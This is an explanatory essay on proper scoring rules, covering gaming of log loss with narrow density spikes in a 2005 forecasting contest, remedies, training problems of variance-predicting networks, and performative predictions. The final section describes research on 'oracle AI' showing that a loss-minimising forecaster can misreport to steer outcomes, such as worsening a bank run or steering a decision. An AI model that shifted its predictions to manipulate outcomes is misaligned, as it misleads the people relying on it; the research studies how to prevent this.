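The Evaluating Predictive Uncertainty Challenge was a contest run by PASCAL, a European network of machine-learning researchers. Quiñonero-Candela, Rasmussen and colleagues (2006), in *Evaluating Predictive Uncertainty Challenge*, describe its purpose as testing how well learning algorithms can make probabilistic predictions instead of the usual point predictions. The *Preface* to the proceedings gives the example of a program that reads mammograms, which should report its uncertainty as well as its best guess because the decision to operate depends on both. Twenty groups competed on two classification and three regression data sets before the deadline of 11 December 2004, and entrants presented their methods at a workshop in Southampton in April 2005.

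For the regression tasks, the organisers used mean squared error and the negative log predictive density (NLPD), which is log loss applied to densities. Entrants described each predictive distribution by its quantiles, the values below which the outcome should fall with given probabilities. The density between two neighbouring quantiles is the probability between them divided by their distance apart, so an entrant could make a spike by placing two quantiles very close together.

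At least one team did this. *Lessons Learned in the Challenge*, a set of workshop slides by Kohonen and Suomela (2005), describes their entry for the Gaze data set, which had 450 training samples. They fitted a regression and put a normal distribution around each prediction. Then they noticed that all the targets were integers between 122 and 1,000. They divided the normal distribution into brackets and replaced the highest one with narrow peaks on the integers, each 2 × 10⁻¹³ wide with a density of 1.5 × 10¹⁰.

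Each peak therefore held 0.3% of the probability. Spreading that 0.3% over the whole unit around the integer would have given a loss of 5.8 nats for a target there. On the peak the loss was −23.4 nats, an improvement of 29.2 nats that came entirely from the narrower width. Narrowing the peaks never raised the loss, because no target fell between two integers. Rounding would have prevented much narrower peaks, because neighbouring double-precision numbers between 512 and 1,024 are 1.1 × 10⁻¹³ apart.

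The entry came second. The slides don't include its score with or without the peaks, so we can't tell how many places the entry gained from them. If only a tenth of the test targets landed on a peak, the average loss would have fallen by 2.9 nats. Another team still finished ahead, which suggests that the winner may have used the integers too, or that the entry lost much of its gain through a few bad misses on other targets.

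Kohonen and Suomela also won on the Outaouais data, but with a different method. The data had 37 input variables and 29,000 training samples. They found that 23 of the variables divided the samples into about 3,500 classes of 13 or 14 points each, and that almost every class contained both training and test points. Within a class, the points looked like a time series, with one variable acting as the time and the target changing slowly. To predict a test point, they took the target of its nearest neighbour in the same class and added a distribution of errors. They had measured this distribution from pairs of training points that were as far apart in time as the test point and its neighbour.

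Kohonen and Suomela's NLPD was −0.88, against −0.65 for second place, so the density they gave to the true value was typically about 26% higher. Their mean squared error was 0.056, worse than the 0.038 that some competitors achieved. Their error distributions had sharp centres and heavy tails, but these shapes came from real differences between training points, and they mention no artificial peaks in the slides. By the definition used here, this wasn't gaming the loss, because their reported densities described the test outcomes better. The score may not have measured what the organisers wanted, though, because a forecaster facing a new time series would have no neighbours to copy from. Kohonen and Suomela asked whether they had modelled the phenomenon or abused the data set.

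### When a narrow peak is a good forecast

The third regression data set, Stereopsis, shows that a forecaster can report tall, narrow densities honestly. Murray and Snelson (2006), in *A Pragmatic Bayesian Approach to Predictive Uncertainty*, plotted the training targets and saw ten separate clusters. They later learnt that the clusters arose because the experimenters had moved a light on a robot arm through a set of fixed depths while two cameras recorded it. The task was to infer the depth from the images.

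After a single neural network for all the data gave error bars that were too wide, they trained a small network for each cluster and another to predict which cluster a test point belonged to. The resulting density had ten peaks, usually with one much taller than the rest. Its mean often fell in the empty space between peaks, and the entry came last on mean squared error, but it was well ahead of the other entrants on NLPD.

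Kohonen and Suomela saw the same ten groups, but they assigned each test point to one group and reported a normal distribution around the predicted depth. They chose the right group for 499 of the 500 test points. The one mistake gave them a huge NLPD and last place. For example, a normal forecast that misses by 30 standard deviations adds about 450 nats to the total loss, or 0.9 to the average over 500 points. Murray and Snelson avoided this by giving some probability to all ten groups.

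The width of a peak is therefore no proof of gaming. On Stereopsis, a forecaster who made the peaks narrower than the real scatter of the targets would have missed some targets and paid for it. On Gaze, narrowing cost nothing. (Murray and Snelson did have doubts about their own success, since the clusters reflected how the experimenters had moved the arm, and a useful model would have to work at depths in between.)

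Other entrants reported smoother densities. Cawley, Talbot and Chapelle (2006) estimated a variance for each prediction on all three regression sets. Cawley later ran a contest that scored forecasts of continuous quantities by log loss. *Prediction Competitions*, a post on the blog hunch.net, warned that luck would play a larger part in deciding the winner of that contest, because the loss on a single case can be infinite and the test sets were fairly small.

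### Why this doesn't contradict propriety

The log loss is strictly proper for densities when the outcome has a true density. Suppose the outcome had a density of 1 between 0 and 1, and a forecaster put 5% of the probability in a spike of width 0.000001. The outcome would land in the spike once in a million cases, and her expected loss would rise by 0.05 nats.

When 5% of the values are exactly 0.5, the true distribution has no density. The forecaster can always score better by making her spike narrower, so there is no report with the lowest expected loss for the theorem to identify.

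All recorded data are like this to some degree, because instruments and computer files round. Suppose every outcome lies on a grid, value i has true probability Pᵢ, and the forecaster puts probability Qᵢ into a spike of width w on each grid value. Her expected loss is

−Σ Pᵢ ln Qᵢ + ln w

The sum is the ordinary log loss for discrete outcomes, and she minimises it by reporting the true probabilities. The last term depends only on the width she picked, and for the Gaze peaks it was −29.2 nats. If all entrants had used the same width, this term would have cancelled and their ranking would have depended only on their probabilities. But an entrant who submitted a smooth density could have had better probabilities for the integers and still lost badly.

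### Removing the reward for narrowness

We can compare remedies using the earlier example, in which 5% of the values are at 0.5. Suppose the data have two decimal places. One forecaster spreads the extra 5% of probability over the whole recording interval, from 0.495 to 0.505, and another puts it in a spike of width 0.000001. The table shows how much each forecast changes the expected loss relative to the original flat forecast.

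| Score | Spread over the interval | Narrow spike |
|---|---|---|
| Log loss at the recorded value | −0.040 | −0.492 |
| Log loss on the interval's probability | −0.040 | −0.040 |
| Log loss after adding noise | −0.040 | +0.051 |
| Continuous ranked probability score | −0.0002 | −0.0002 |

The most direct remedy is to score the interval. A recorded 0.50 means only that the quantity was between 0.495 and 0.505, so the scorer adds up the forecast probability in that interval and takes minus its logarithm. That probability can't exceed 1, so the loss can't go below zero. Both forecasters still get credit for discovering that 0.5 is common, which is worth 0.04 nats, but the width of the spike no longer matters. On Gaze, a peak holding 0.3% would have given a loss of 5.8 nats however narrow it was. Honest entrants with smooth forecasts lose almost nothing, because the change shifts the scores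 of all densities that barely vary within an interval by about the same constant.

The organisers have to know the recording step. The step can be hard to identify if someone has rescaled the data, and people often round some readings more coarsely than others. The organisers can safely use the finest step. If readings then pile up on multiples of ten, a forecaster who expects this is describing the recorded data correctly.

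Adding noise gets to a similar place by changing the outcome. Researchers who fit density models to images do this routinely, because the brightness of a pixel is usually one of 256 integers, and a model could otherwise put a spike on each. They add a random number between 0 and 1 to every pixel value before computing the density. For a recorded integer x, noise u and reported density f, the average loss satisfies

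−∫ ln f(x + u) du ≥ −ln ∫ f(x + u) du

where both integrals run from 0 to 1. The right-hand side is the log loss on the total probability of the interval, so no arrangement of the density within an interval can beat the discrete loss. The two sides are equal only when the density is flat across the interval. A narrow spike does badly because the noise nearly always moves the outcome off it.

The noise has to be as wide as the recording step. If it is ten times narrower, a forecaster can still gain 2.3 nats on each hit by concentrating her density where the shifted values can fall. She must not know the noise in advance, or she could put spikes on the shifted values themselves. The noise also makes the score slightly random, but the scorer can reduce this by averaging over several draws.

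A minimum width for peaks limits the gain but removes it only if the minimum is at least as wide as the recording step. With a minimum of 0.001 on Gaze, every hit would still have been worth 6.9 nats. The organisers could instead smooth every forecast, but this gives forecasters a new reason to misreport. If the truth is normal with variance 1 and the smoothing adds variance 0.01, the best report has variance 0.99. Adding noise with the same distribution as the smoothing to the outcomes makes the honest report best again.

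Landsgesell, Knoll and Wenzel (2026) smooth some forecasts in this way in *ScoringBench*, a benchmark that compares models on 101 regression data sets. When a model doesn't produce its own histogram, they convert its distribution into one with equal bins before computing density-based scores, and they describe this as effectively a smoothing scheme. They also drop data sets with only a few distinct target values. That would exclude the most obvious cases, but a data set with thousands of distinct values can still have 5% of its outcomes on one of them.

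Replacing the logarithm with a squared error doesn't help if the score still depends on the density. One of the losses in ScoringBench is a version of the Brier score for continuous outcomes, defined as the integral of the squared density minus twice the density at the outcome. In the running example, the flat forecast has an expected loss of −1, and the forecast with the narrow spike has one of about −2,501. The Brier score is protected against extreme values because it scores probabilities, so a version that scores densities loses that protection.

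### The continuous ranked probability score

Kohonen and Suomela proposed that future contests use the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), either instead of NLPD or alongside it. The CRPS reads the cumulative distribution F, where F(x) is the reported probability that the outcome will be at most x. Written as a loss, for an outcome y, it is

CRPS = ∫ (F(x) − 1{x ≥ y})² dx

where the bracketed indicator is 1 when x is at least y and 0 otherwise. At each threshold x, the integrand is the Brier score for the yes-or-no question of whether the outcome is at most x, and the integral adds these scores up over all thresholds. As Landsgesell and colleagues note, if the forecaster puts all her probability on one value, the CRPS equals the absolute error.

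Narrowing a spike hardly changes F, because the same probability still accumulates at almost the same place. In the example, moving 5% of the probability onto 0.5 lowers the expected CRPS from 0.1625 to 0.1623, and making the spike narrower has no visible effect. The CRPS is never negative. It can also be computed for a forecast that consists only of a finite sample of possible outcomes, whereas NLPD cannot, because such a forecast has no density. If a model draws the values 2 and 4 and the outcome is 3, the CRPS is 0.5.

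CRPS provides this protection but has low sensitivity to rare events. Suppose a quantity is 1 in 1% of cases and 0 otherwise, and a forecaster puts the chance of a 1 at only 0.01%. Her expected CRPS is about 1% worse than with the correct probability, while her expected log loss is 65% worse. Someone who insures against floods would probably prefer log loss. Lightning UQ Box cites the opposite complaint, that log loss can overemphasize the tails.

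### Should only the observed point count?

Log loss depends only on the density a forecast gives to the observed outcome, a property called locality. Its supporters consider this fair because, they argue, the outcome is the only evidence about the forecast, so two forecasters who gave it the same density did equally well. Locality also makes comparisons independent of the scale of measurement. If hydrologists forecast the logarithm of a river's flow instead of the flow, every forecaster's density at the outcome changes by the same factor, so the differences between their losses stay the same. Under the CRPS, the forecaster who does better on one scale can do worse on the other.

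The case against locality is that it ignores distance. Suppose one forecaster gives a 95% chance to a temperature of 21 degrees and 5% to 20, while another gives 95% to 35 degrees and 5% to 20. If the temperature is 20, both have a log loss of 3.0 nats. Their CRPS values are 0.9 and 13.5 degrees, which is closer to how a farmer would judge them. Kohonen and Suomela also objected that NLPD rewards information of little use. For example, the Gaze peaks squeeze the probability to within 10⁻¹³ of each integer, which doesn't help anyone who needs an estimate between 122 and 1,000.

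Their objection about distance is good, but the spikes are not really an argument against locality. Log loss on the recording interval is still local, since it depends only on the probability of the interval that occurred, and it does not reward spikes. An organiser who fixes the interval can choose between log loss and the CRPS according to which errors matter.

The choice of scoring rule matters even when nobody games the score, because proper scores can rank imperfect forecasts differently, as they did for the Italian earthquake models. Model rankings in the ScoringBench results also changed with the scoring rule. Landsgesell and colleagues also cite a 2013 study by Merkle and Steyvers in which rankings by Brier score and log score had a correlation of only 0.15. They recommend telling forecasters in advance which score will apply, since a model trained on a limited sample will fit best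 whatever its loss emphasises.

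## Regression networks that report their own variance

Entrants in the 2005 contest mostly built their densities by hand. A neural network can instead learn a density from data, usually a normal distribution whose mean and variance both depend on the input. Nix and Weigend proposed this in 1994, and it remains the standard way to train a regression network that estimates its own uncertainty. The training loss is the density's log loss, called the Gaussian negative log-likelihood. The best-known problem with this loss is almost the opposite of a narrow spike, because the network outputs a large variance where it predicts badly, and its predictions there may then stop improving.

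### The loss and its gradients

If the network reports a mean μ and a variance σ², and the outcome is y, the loss (with constants dropped) is

½ ln σ² + (y − μ)²/(2σ²)

If the loss had only the second term, a network could bring it close to zero by reporting a very large variance. The logarithm prevents this because it increases with the variance. *Can bin-wise scaling improve consistency and adaptivity of prediction uncertainty* (2023) describes the two terms as measuring sharpness and calibration. For a given error, the loss is lowest when σ equals the size of the error.

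The optimiser adjusts the two outputs by following these gradients:

- for the mean, (μ − y)/σ²
- for the variance, (σ² − (y − μ)²)/(2σ⁴)

Suppose a network makes the same prediction throughout some region, and it is 3 too high for half of the inputs and 3 too low for the rest. If the network reports a standard deviation of 1, the loss is 4.5 nats per case. Raising the standard deviation to 3 cuts the loss to ln 3 + 0.5, or 1.60, without making the predicted mean any more accurate. At each input, the gradient that would correct the mean falls from 3 to 1/3.

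The harm comes from the gradient shrinking more in some regions than in others. If it shrank by the same factor everywhere, larger steps would make up for it, and some popular optimisers rescale their steps automatically. Suppose that elsewhere the same network has errors of 0.01 and reports a matching standard deviation. The gradient there is 100, which is 300 times as large as in the region with errors of 3. Under squared error, the gradient would be the size of the error, so it would instead be 300 times as large in the region with errors of 3.

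### Better calibration, worse learning

Reporting the larger variance isn't gaming by the definition used so far. The errors are about 3, so a standard deviation of 3 describes the outcomes better than a standard deviation of 1, and this better calibration lowers the loss by 2.90 nats. Like the forecaster who always said 0.5, the network is now calibrated but doesn't distinguish between cases.

The loss also remains proper. *Uncertainty Quantification for Regression Using Proper Scoring Rules* (Fishkov, Kotelevskii and colleagues, 2025) extends the earlier split of expected loss into entropy and divergence to cover continuous outcomes. If the noise in the example has a standard deviation of 0.1, reporting the right mean and variance would give an expected loss of −1.80, which is 3.40 nats lower than the 1.60 the network has reached. Strict propriety guarantees that the expected loss is lowest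 at the true mean and variance, but not that an optimiser will find them. A network can usually raise its reported variance across a region by changing a few parameters, but to correct the mean it has to learn the shape of the function.

The reported variance can still mislead someone who takes it for noise in the data. An engineer might conclude that an object moves unpredictably when the network has merely failed to learn how it moves.

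### A sine wave that the network could not fit

Seitzer, Tavakoli and colleagues (2022), in *On the Pitfalls of Heteroscedastic Uncertainty Estimation with Probabilistic Neural Networks*, showed how severe this can be on a very simple problem ("heteroscedastic" means that the noise varies with the input). They trained a network on a sine wave of height 0.4 with noise of standard deviation 0.01. The network reached the best possible fit in 100,000 updates when trained with squared error, but with the Gaussian likelihood it still fitted only part of the wave after ten million. None of the optimisers and settings they tried with the likelihood brought the typical error below 0.1.

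The network began with roughly the best straight line and a variance that matched the errors around it. This position is stable because the errors above and below the line largely cancel. The network then began to fit the wave from the left edge. As the errors there shrank, so did the predicted variance σ², which gave those points more influence over the next update. Seitzer and colleagues describe this as "rich get richer". For the mean, training with this loss is equivalent to using squared error on a sample in which each point appears in proportion to 1/σ². Each point in the badly fitted region ended up with an effective chance of being sampled of about 1 in 100,000, compared with 1 in 1,000 under uniform sampling.

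A flat line through the wave, with the best constant variance, has an expected loss of −0.76 nats, compared with −4.11 for the true curve. Fitting the parts of the wave that the optimiser never fitted would therefore have lowered the loss there by more than 3 nats per point.

Sluijterman, Cator and Heskes (2023), in *Optimal Training of Mean Variance Estimation Neural Networks*, reproduced the failure and offered a second explanation, that the loss has many local minima. In their example, half the data have mean 2 and standard deviation 0.5, and the other half have mean 5 and standard deviation 0.1. The model can fit a separate variance to each half but only one mean to both. A mean near 5 gives an average loss of about −0.10, and a mean near 2 gives 0.70. Halfway between them the loss is 0.93, so an optimiser that starts near 2 would have to increase the loss before it could reach the lower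 minimum near 5. Squared error on the same data has a single minimum, at 3.5. A real network can predict different means for different inputs, so the example only illustrates how such local minima arise.

### The beta-weighted loss

The remedy that Seitzer and colleagues proposed, β-NLL, multiplies each point's loss by σ^(2β), where β is a constant between 0 and 1. The optimiser treats this factor as a fixed weight and doesn't try to reduce it. The gradient for the mean becomes

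(μ − y)/σ^(2−2β)

With β = 0 this is the ordinary loss, and with β = 1 the gradient for the mean is the same as under squared error. In the earlier example, raising the standard deviation from 1 to 3 divides that gradient by 9 with β = 0 and by 3 with β = 0.5, and leaves it unchanged with β = 1. The best mean and variance are the same for every β.

They are the same only because the weight is fixed during each update. If the optimiser could also lower the loss by changing the weight, then with β = 1 the best stated variance would be 0.37 whatever the errors were. The weighted formula is therefore not a proper score, and Seitzer and colleagues advise monitoring training with the original likelihood.

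The table gives some of their results as root mean squared errors on test data. The first three rows are standard small regression data sets, and the last two involve predicting how an object will move, one in a one-dimensional world and one in a simulated robot task.

| Data | Ordinary likelihood | β = 0.5 | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | 2.25 | 1.12 | 0.92 |
| Naval | 0.0021 | 0.0006 | 0.0004 |
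| Yacht | 1.22 | 2.35 | 0.78 |
| ObjectSlide | 0.0192 | 0.0064 | 0.0068 |
| Fetch-PickAndPlace | 0.00163 | 0.00096 | 0.00103 |

The weighting usually helped, but it made predictions worse on Yacht, which has only 308 cases. Squared error was the most accurate, or statistically tied for most accurate, on all 12 small data sets, compared with 7 for β = 0.5 and 5 for the ordinary likelihood. On ObjectSlide, the ordinary likelihood gave very accurate predictions for easy cases but neglected a long tail of hard ones. Seitzer and colleagues found that the neglected cases captured the physical interactions that mattered most.

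### When down-weighting helps

Giving less weight to high-variance points makes an estimate more precise if the variance is real noise. Suppose we take 200 readings of one quantity, half with noise of standard deviation 1 and half with 0.1. The standard error is 0.050 for a plain average and 0.010 for an average weighted by 1/σ². Sluijterman and colleagues use the general version of this argument to explain why learning the variance can improve the predicted mean. The weighting harms the fit when the reported variance reflects the network's own errors, which is likely early in training.

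Later results are mixed, as this argument suggests. *Halo* (2026) reports that networks made better point forecasts of time series when they also learned the scale of the errors. *Amplitude Uncertainties Everywhere All at Once* (2025) found that training with the learned-variance loss gave more accurate predictions than training with squared error. But *Beyond Homoscedasticity* (2026) still treats the suppressed gradient, which it calls "optimization laziness", as a problem for data in which some target values are rare.

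Jordahn, Harrison and colleagues (2026) make the most direct challenge in *Deep Heteroskedastic Regression*. They trained large networks on molecular, image and tabular data, stopped when the predicted mean performed best on held-out data, and then rescaled the variances on the same held-out data. With this setup, they generally saw no optimisation problem. For predicting age from photographs of faces, the mean absolute error was 4.86 years with the ordinary likelihood and 4.88 with squared error. They suspect that other researchers stopped training when the likelihood on validation data was best. A network's variances can become too small for new data while its mean is still improving, so stopping at that point could be too early.

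Early stopping can't explain the failure on the sine wave, where the network still fit poorly after ten million updates. But the sine wave has almost no noise, so the reported standard deviation can fall to 0.01 where the fit is good while staying near 0.28 where it is bad. An error in the bad region then counts about 800 times less. Nobody can predict age exactly from photographs of faces, so an accurate variance can't fall that far even in well-fitted regions. The failure therefore seems real, but most likely where a function is nearly noise-free and parts of it are hard to learn.

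### Variances that shrink to zero

A flexible network can also fail in the opposite direction, by fitting its training data exactly. It can then lower the training loss indefinitely by predicting ever smaller variances, because a probability density has no upper limit. Wong-Toi, Boyd and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effect of Regularization on Nonparametric Mean-Variance Regression*, prove for an idealised model that the unregularised loss has no finite minimum. Penalising the complexity of only the mean or only the variance doesn't solve the problem. With penalties on both, they found a narrow range of settings that worked. Outside that range, the solutions changed sharply to treating nearly all the variation in the data as signal or nearly all of it as noise.

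This kind of shrinkage games the training loss, but it shows up as a high loss on new data. If a network reports a standard deviation of 0.001 and its errors on new data are 0.5, its loss on those data is about 125,000 nats. Multiplying every reported standard deviation by 500 would lower that loss to −0.19 nats. Jordahn and colleagues found that networks trained end to end often ranked cases correctly by uncertainty even when the overall scale was far too small, which is why rescaling by one constant chosen on held-out data worked so well.

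### Training the mean separately

The simplest way to protect the mean is a warm-up, in which the variance stays fixed until the network has learned a reasonable mean. Nix and Weigend recommended this in 1994, and Sluijterman and colleagues found that it solved the sine-wave problem. Penalizing the variance more strongly than the mean also solved the problem, without a warm-up.

Stirn, Wessels and colleagues (2022), in *Faithful Heteroscedastic Regression with Neural Networks*, train the mean and variance together but give the mean exactly the gradient it would have under squared error. They also stop the variance from changing any layers it shares with the mean. The mean is then provably the same as that of a network trained on squared error alone. On the Naval data, with targets rescaled to unit variance, the typical error was 0.025 with this method and 0.533 with the ordinary likelihood.

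Blocking the variance can keep information about noise out of the shared layers. Suppose one input determines the mean and another determines only how noisy the outcome is. Predicting the mean doesn't require the second input, so the last layer of a network trained to do that may have lost it. Jordahn and colleagues therefore train the network first, then fit the variance on held-out data, using the network's earlier layers as well as its last. Their method matched or beat jointly trained networks on most tasks, and on one molecular property it did so with only 200 held-out cases. It did worse than β-NLL on California house prices.

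| Remedy | Main cost |
|---|---|
| β-NLL | β needs choosing, and the mean may still be worse than under squared error |
| Warm-up | Someone must judge when the mean has converged |
| Separate penalties | More settings to search |
| Stirn and colleagues' method | The mean can't benefit from down-weighting real noise |
| Variance fitted afterwards | It needs held-out data, and the mean gains nothing |
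| Student's t-distribution with a prior on the variance | More computation, about double the training time for one version |

The last remedy replaces the normal distribution with one that allows for uncertainty about the variance. In the tests by Seitzer and colleagues, such methods usually had better likelihoods than β-NLL but less accurate means. The network can also output natural parameters, which are combinations of the mean and variance. *Amplitude Uncertainties Everywhere All at Once* found that this made training steadier but gave the least accurate predictions on noise-free data. Researchers haven't settled on one method. *CAAL* (2026), a paper on atmospheric data, compares its own loss with β-NLL, the method of Stirn and colleagues, and a version with natural parameters.

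### Less uncertainty or better-measured uncertainty

Researchers often use the same likelihood loss to judge which method measures uncertainty best. In *Quantification vs. Reduction*, a 2025 workshop poster marked as work in progress, Kelen, Jung and Benczúr object that this mixes the accuracy of the mean with the quality of the stated uncertainty. A method can lower its loss just by making smaller errors.

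For example, suppose one network's errors have a standard deviation of 1, and it reports 1. Its expected loss is 0.5. Another network's errors have a standard deviation of 0.5, but it reports 0.3, and its expected loss is 0.18. The second network has the lower loss despite being clearly overconfident, because its predicted mean is more accurate. Kelen and colleagues question how much of the reported progress in measuring uncertainty is really progress in reducing it.

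They also argue that the theory of scoring rules doesn't apply here, because if the data contain no noise, the stated variance only estimates the network's own error, which changes whenever the mean does. They are right that the variance alone has no fixed target while the mean is still changing. But it doesn't follow that propriety fails, since the outcome's distribution doesn't depend on the network, and the log loss still favours the true distribution over any other report of mean and variance together.

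Comparing methods that share the same mean separates the effect of the reported variance from the effect of the mean. In experiments by Jordahn and colleagues on one molecular energy, a network with a single constant variance had a test loss of −2.85. Fitting a variance for each input afterwards lowered the loss to −3.46. Both versions had a mean absolute error of 5.64, so the whole gain came from the reported variances.

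## Predictions that change what they are scored on

A regression network's report has no effect on the outcome it is scored on, but a published forecast can change how likely an event is. If a newspaper reports that a bank will probably suffer a run, readers withdraw their money and make the run more likely. A forecast of heavy traffic can make congestion less likely, because drivers take another road. Machine-learning researchers call such forecasts performative predictions.

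The proof that log loss is strictly proper assumes that the true chance stays fixed while the report varies. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) points out that McCarthy stated this assumption explicitly in 1956. When it fails, a strictly proper rule can reward a false report.

### A false report with a lower loss

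After the forecaster publishes a report p, the event has probability f(p). A fixed point is a report that equals the resulting probability, so f(p) = p. There is at least one fixed point if f is continuous, and exactly one if changing the report always changes the probability by at most some fixed fraction (less than 1) of the change in the report.

When f jumps, there may be no forecast that matches the probability it produces. Boeken and colleagues give a stylised Covid-19 example in which the authorities impose social distancing whenever the forecast chance of a large wave is above one half. If distancing always prevents the wave, and the wave always occurs without distancing, every possible forecast is wrong.

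For a gentler example, let f(p) = 0.1 + 0.8p. The only fixed point is 0.5.

| Report | True chance after the report | Expected log loss | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.500 | 0.693 | 0.250 |
| 0.70 | 0.660 | 0.645 | 0.226 |
| 0.90 | 0.820 | 0.501 | 0.154 |
| 0.96 | 0.868 | 0.460 | 0.123 |
| 1.00 | 0.900 | infinite | 0.100 |

The honest report has the highest loss of the first four under both rules. Expected log loss is the entropy plus the divergence, and the report now affects both. Moving the report from 0.5 to 0.96 makes the event more predictable, which cuts the entropy from 0.693 to 0.390. The new report misstates the event's chance, but this adds a divergence of only 0.070, so the forecaster's expected loss falls.

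Under log loss, her best report is about 0.963 or 0.037, which are equally good because the example is symmetric. Under the Brier score, it is 0 or 1. She avoids 0 and 1 under log loss only because the event remains uncertain even if she reports one of them, and a miss would then give her an infinite loss.

How much influence does she need before misreporting pays? Keep the fixed point at 0.5, let the slope of f be a, and move the report a small distance ε away. The entropy falls by about 2a²ε², and the divergence rises by about 2(1 − a)²ε². The expected loss therefore changes by

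2(1 − 2a)ε²

which is negative once a exceeds one half. With a smaller slope, 0.5 remains the best report.

That threshold applies only because entropy is flat at 0.5. Elsewhere, moving the report slightly towards whichever of 0 or 1 is nearer lowers the entropy by more than the misstatement adds to the loss. Suppose the fixed point is 0.7 and the slope is 0.3. The best report is then about 0.795, which makes the true chance 0.728 and lowers the expected loss from 0.611 to 0.597.

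### How inaccurate the best report can be

Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues studied this problem because they were interested in "oracle AI", a proposed kind of system that only makes predictions and pursues no goals in the world. Their paper, *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023), proves that the problem is general. For any strictly proper rule and any probability strictly between 0 and 1, there is some f that has this probability as its only fixed point, but for which another report scores better. This can happen even if a change in the report always changes the actual probability by a smaller amount.

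Nor are such cases rare. For log loss with two outcomes, setting the slope of the expected loss to zero gives

p − f(p) = f′(p) × p(1 − p) ln(p/(1 − p))

The left-hand side is the error in the best report. It is zero only if the report has no influence at that point or if p is 0.5. An f generated by a smooth random process will almost never meet either condition at a fixed point. Oesterheld and colleagues prove this for any number of outcomes and any twice-differentiable strictly proper rule.

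The same equation limits the error. The factor multiplying f′(p) is at most about 0.22, so if the slope of f is at most 0.25, the best report is within 0.056 of the true chance. For the Brier score, the factor is p − ½, which allows an error of up to 0.125 for the same slopes. In simulations with two outcomes and a straight-line f, the worst errors reached these limits for slopes up to one half.

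They also drew 1,000 random linear relationships among five outcomes, of which 948 gave a result within the time limit. Under the Brier score, the best report was on average a straight-line distance of 0.100 from the true probabilities, and in a quarter of cases it was more than 0.138 away. These figures describe a toy model, and nobody knows how strongly a typical real forecast affects its outcome.

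Their bank-run example has three fixed points:

f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9)

A newspaper could honestly report a 10%, 60% or 90% chance of a run. Reports of 10% and 90% have the same expected log loss, 0.325, although the 90% report is far worse for the bank. The lowest expected loss, 0.252, comes from reporting about 97%, which raises the true chance to about 94%. A forecaster who cares only about log loss would therefore help cause the run and also exaggerate its chance.

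### Scoring rules built for influence

With two outcomes, a suitable scoring rule can make the best report as close to honest as one likes. Oesterheld and colleagues use a rule under which an honest forecaster's expected score grows with her report p as e^(Kp), so the factor in the equation above becomes 1/K. If the slope of f never exceeds 0.5, setting K to 50 keeps the error within 0.01.

However, the stakes become very uneven. With K at 50, a small misstatement is penalized about 4,000 times as heavily when the true chance is two thirds as when it is one half. A human expert would need absurdly large payments at one end of the scale, and a model trained with this rule might learn almost nothing at the other end. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every rule with the same guarantee has stakes that vary exponentially. With three outcomes, no proper rule gives the guarantee, because when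 the influence is small, the worst-case error grows at least in proportion to it.

The exponential rule also favours some honest reports over others. In the bank example, it would favour the fixed point at 90%, unless the organiser applied it to the chance of no run. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) had already found a simple class of rules that discourages manipulation in two-outcome forecasts, but its model includes audits of the forecaster.

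Boeken and colleagues instead remove the entropy from the score. Suppose n outcomes follow the same report p, and the event happens in a share p̂ of them. Their version of the Brier score is

(p̂ − p)² − p̂(1 − p̂)/(n − 1)

The second term corrects for chance variation in p̂, so the average is exactly (f(p) − p)². In the running example this is zero at 0.5 and 0.0085 at 0.96, and making the event more predictable does not improve the score. The organiser needs at least two outcomes under the same forecast and conditions. A hospital that shows one risk estimate to many similar patients could collect them, but a newspaper can observe only one outcome for a given bank.

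### Fitting past data and optimising influence

A forecaster who wants the lowest possible loss has two reasons to change her report, which appear as two terms in the slope of the expected log loss:

(p − f(p))/(p(1 − p)) − f′(p) ln(p/(1 − p))

The first term moves the reported probability towards the current chance of the event. The second comes from the report's effect on that chance. The second term is absent when a model is fitted to a fixed set of past data, as in ordinary pretraining. Pretraining therefore gives a language model no incentive to make the world more predictable, even if people later act on its predictions.

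Developers can also keep the second term out when they retrain on new data. They publish a report, record the outcomes, fit a new report to those outcomes as if they were fixed, and repeat. In the running example, each new report equals f of the last one, so starting from 0.96, the reports are 0.868, then 0.794, then 0.736, and eventually 0.5. Oesterheld and colleagues show that several learning methods of this type end at or near fixed points.

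Which fixed point the reports reach depends on where they start. In the bank example, reports that start above 60% (but short of certainty about what follows) drift to 90%, and those that start below 60% drift to 10%. The procedure can therefore settle on a run without optimizing for one. In the Covid-19 example, which has no fixed point, the reports would alternate between 0 and 1 forever.

Leaving influence out of the gradient doesn't guarantee that a model will never exploit it. Hudson (2024), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, lists four ways in which it could happen:

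- The model searches over possible reports and picks the one with the best expected score.
- Developers or markets select among whole models by their realised scores.
- A model trained only on historical data generalises in an unwanted way once it can affect outcomes.
- Developers build a powerful model by some method other than gradient updates.

Selection is the easiest to see in the running example. Suppose a company deploys two models, one that always outputs 0.5 and one that always outputs 0.96. If it keeps the model with the lower loss, it will keep the second. This happens even if neither model represents its own influence.

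### Withholding the prediction

Another remedy is to score only predictions that nobody reads. Oracle AI researchers have proposed asking a system about counterfactual worlds that it can't influence. An organiser could seal some reports at random and compute the loss on those alone once the outcomes are known. The true chance in those cases doesn't depend on the report, so strict propriety applies again.

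But the answer then describes a world without the forecast. Suppose a run has a 30% chance if the newspaper prints nothing. The best sealed report is 0.3, but under the running example's f, printing it would make the true chance 34%. That gap is small, but it could be large for a warning that prompts an evacuation. People must also act without the forecast each time it is sealed. Forecasters can get part of the benefit of sealing by predicting only the near future. Boeken and colleagues mention Covid-19 forecasts with horizons so short that policy had little time to respond.

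### Competition between forecasters

When a forecast affects the outcome only through someone's decision, the decision maker can ask for a separate forecast for each option. For example, a traffic forecaster would predict how long each route takes if drivers use it. Once the option is fixed, the outcome doesn't depend on the report, so a correct forecast always exists.

The forecaster can still gain by steering the decision. In an example from Othman and Sandholm (2010), a good outcome has a 50% chance under the first option and a 25% chance under the second. The decision maker takes whichever option has the higher reported chance. If the forecaster reports honestly, the decision maker takes the first option, and her expected log loss is 0.693. If she claims that the first option has only a 20% chance, the decision maker takes the second, and her honest report of 25% for that option gives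 her an expected loss of 0.562. Nobody tests the false claim, because the decision maker doesn't take the first option. Boeken and colleagues prove that ordinary proper scoring rules can't in general prevent manipulation, even when the forecaster reports on every option.

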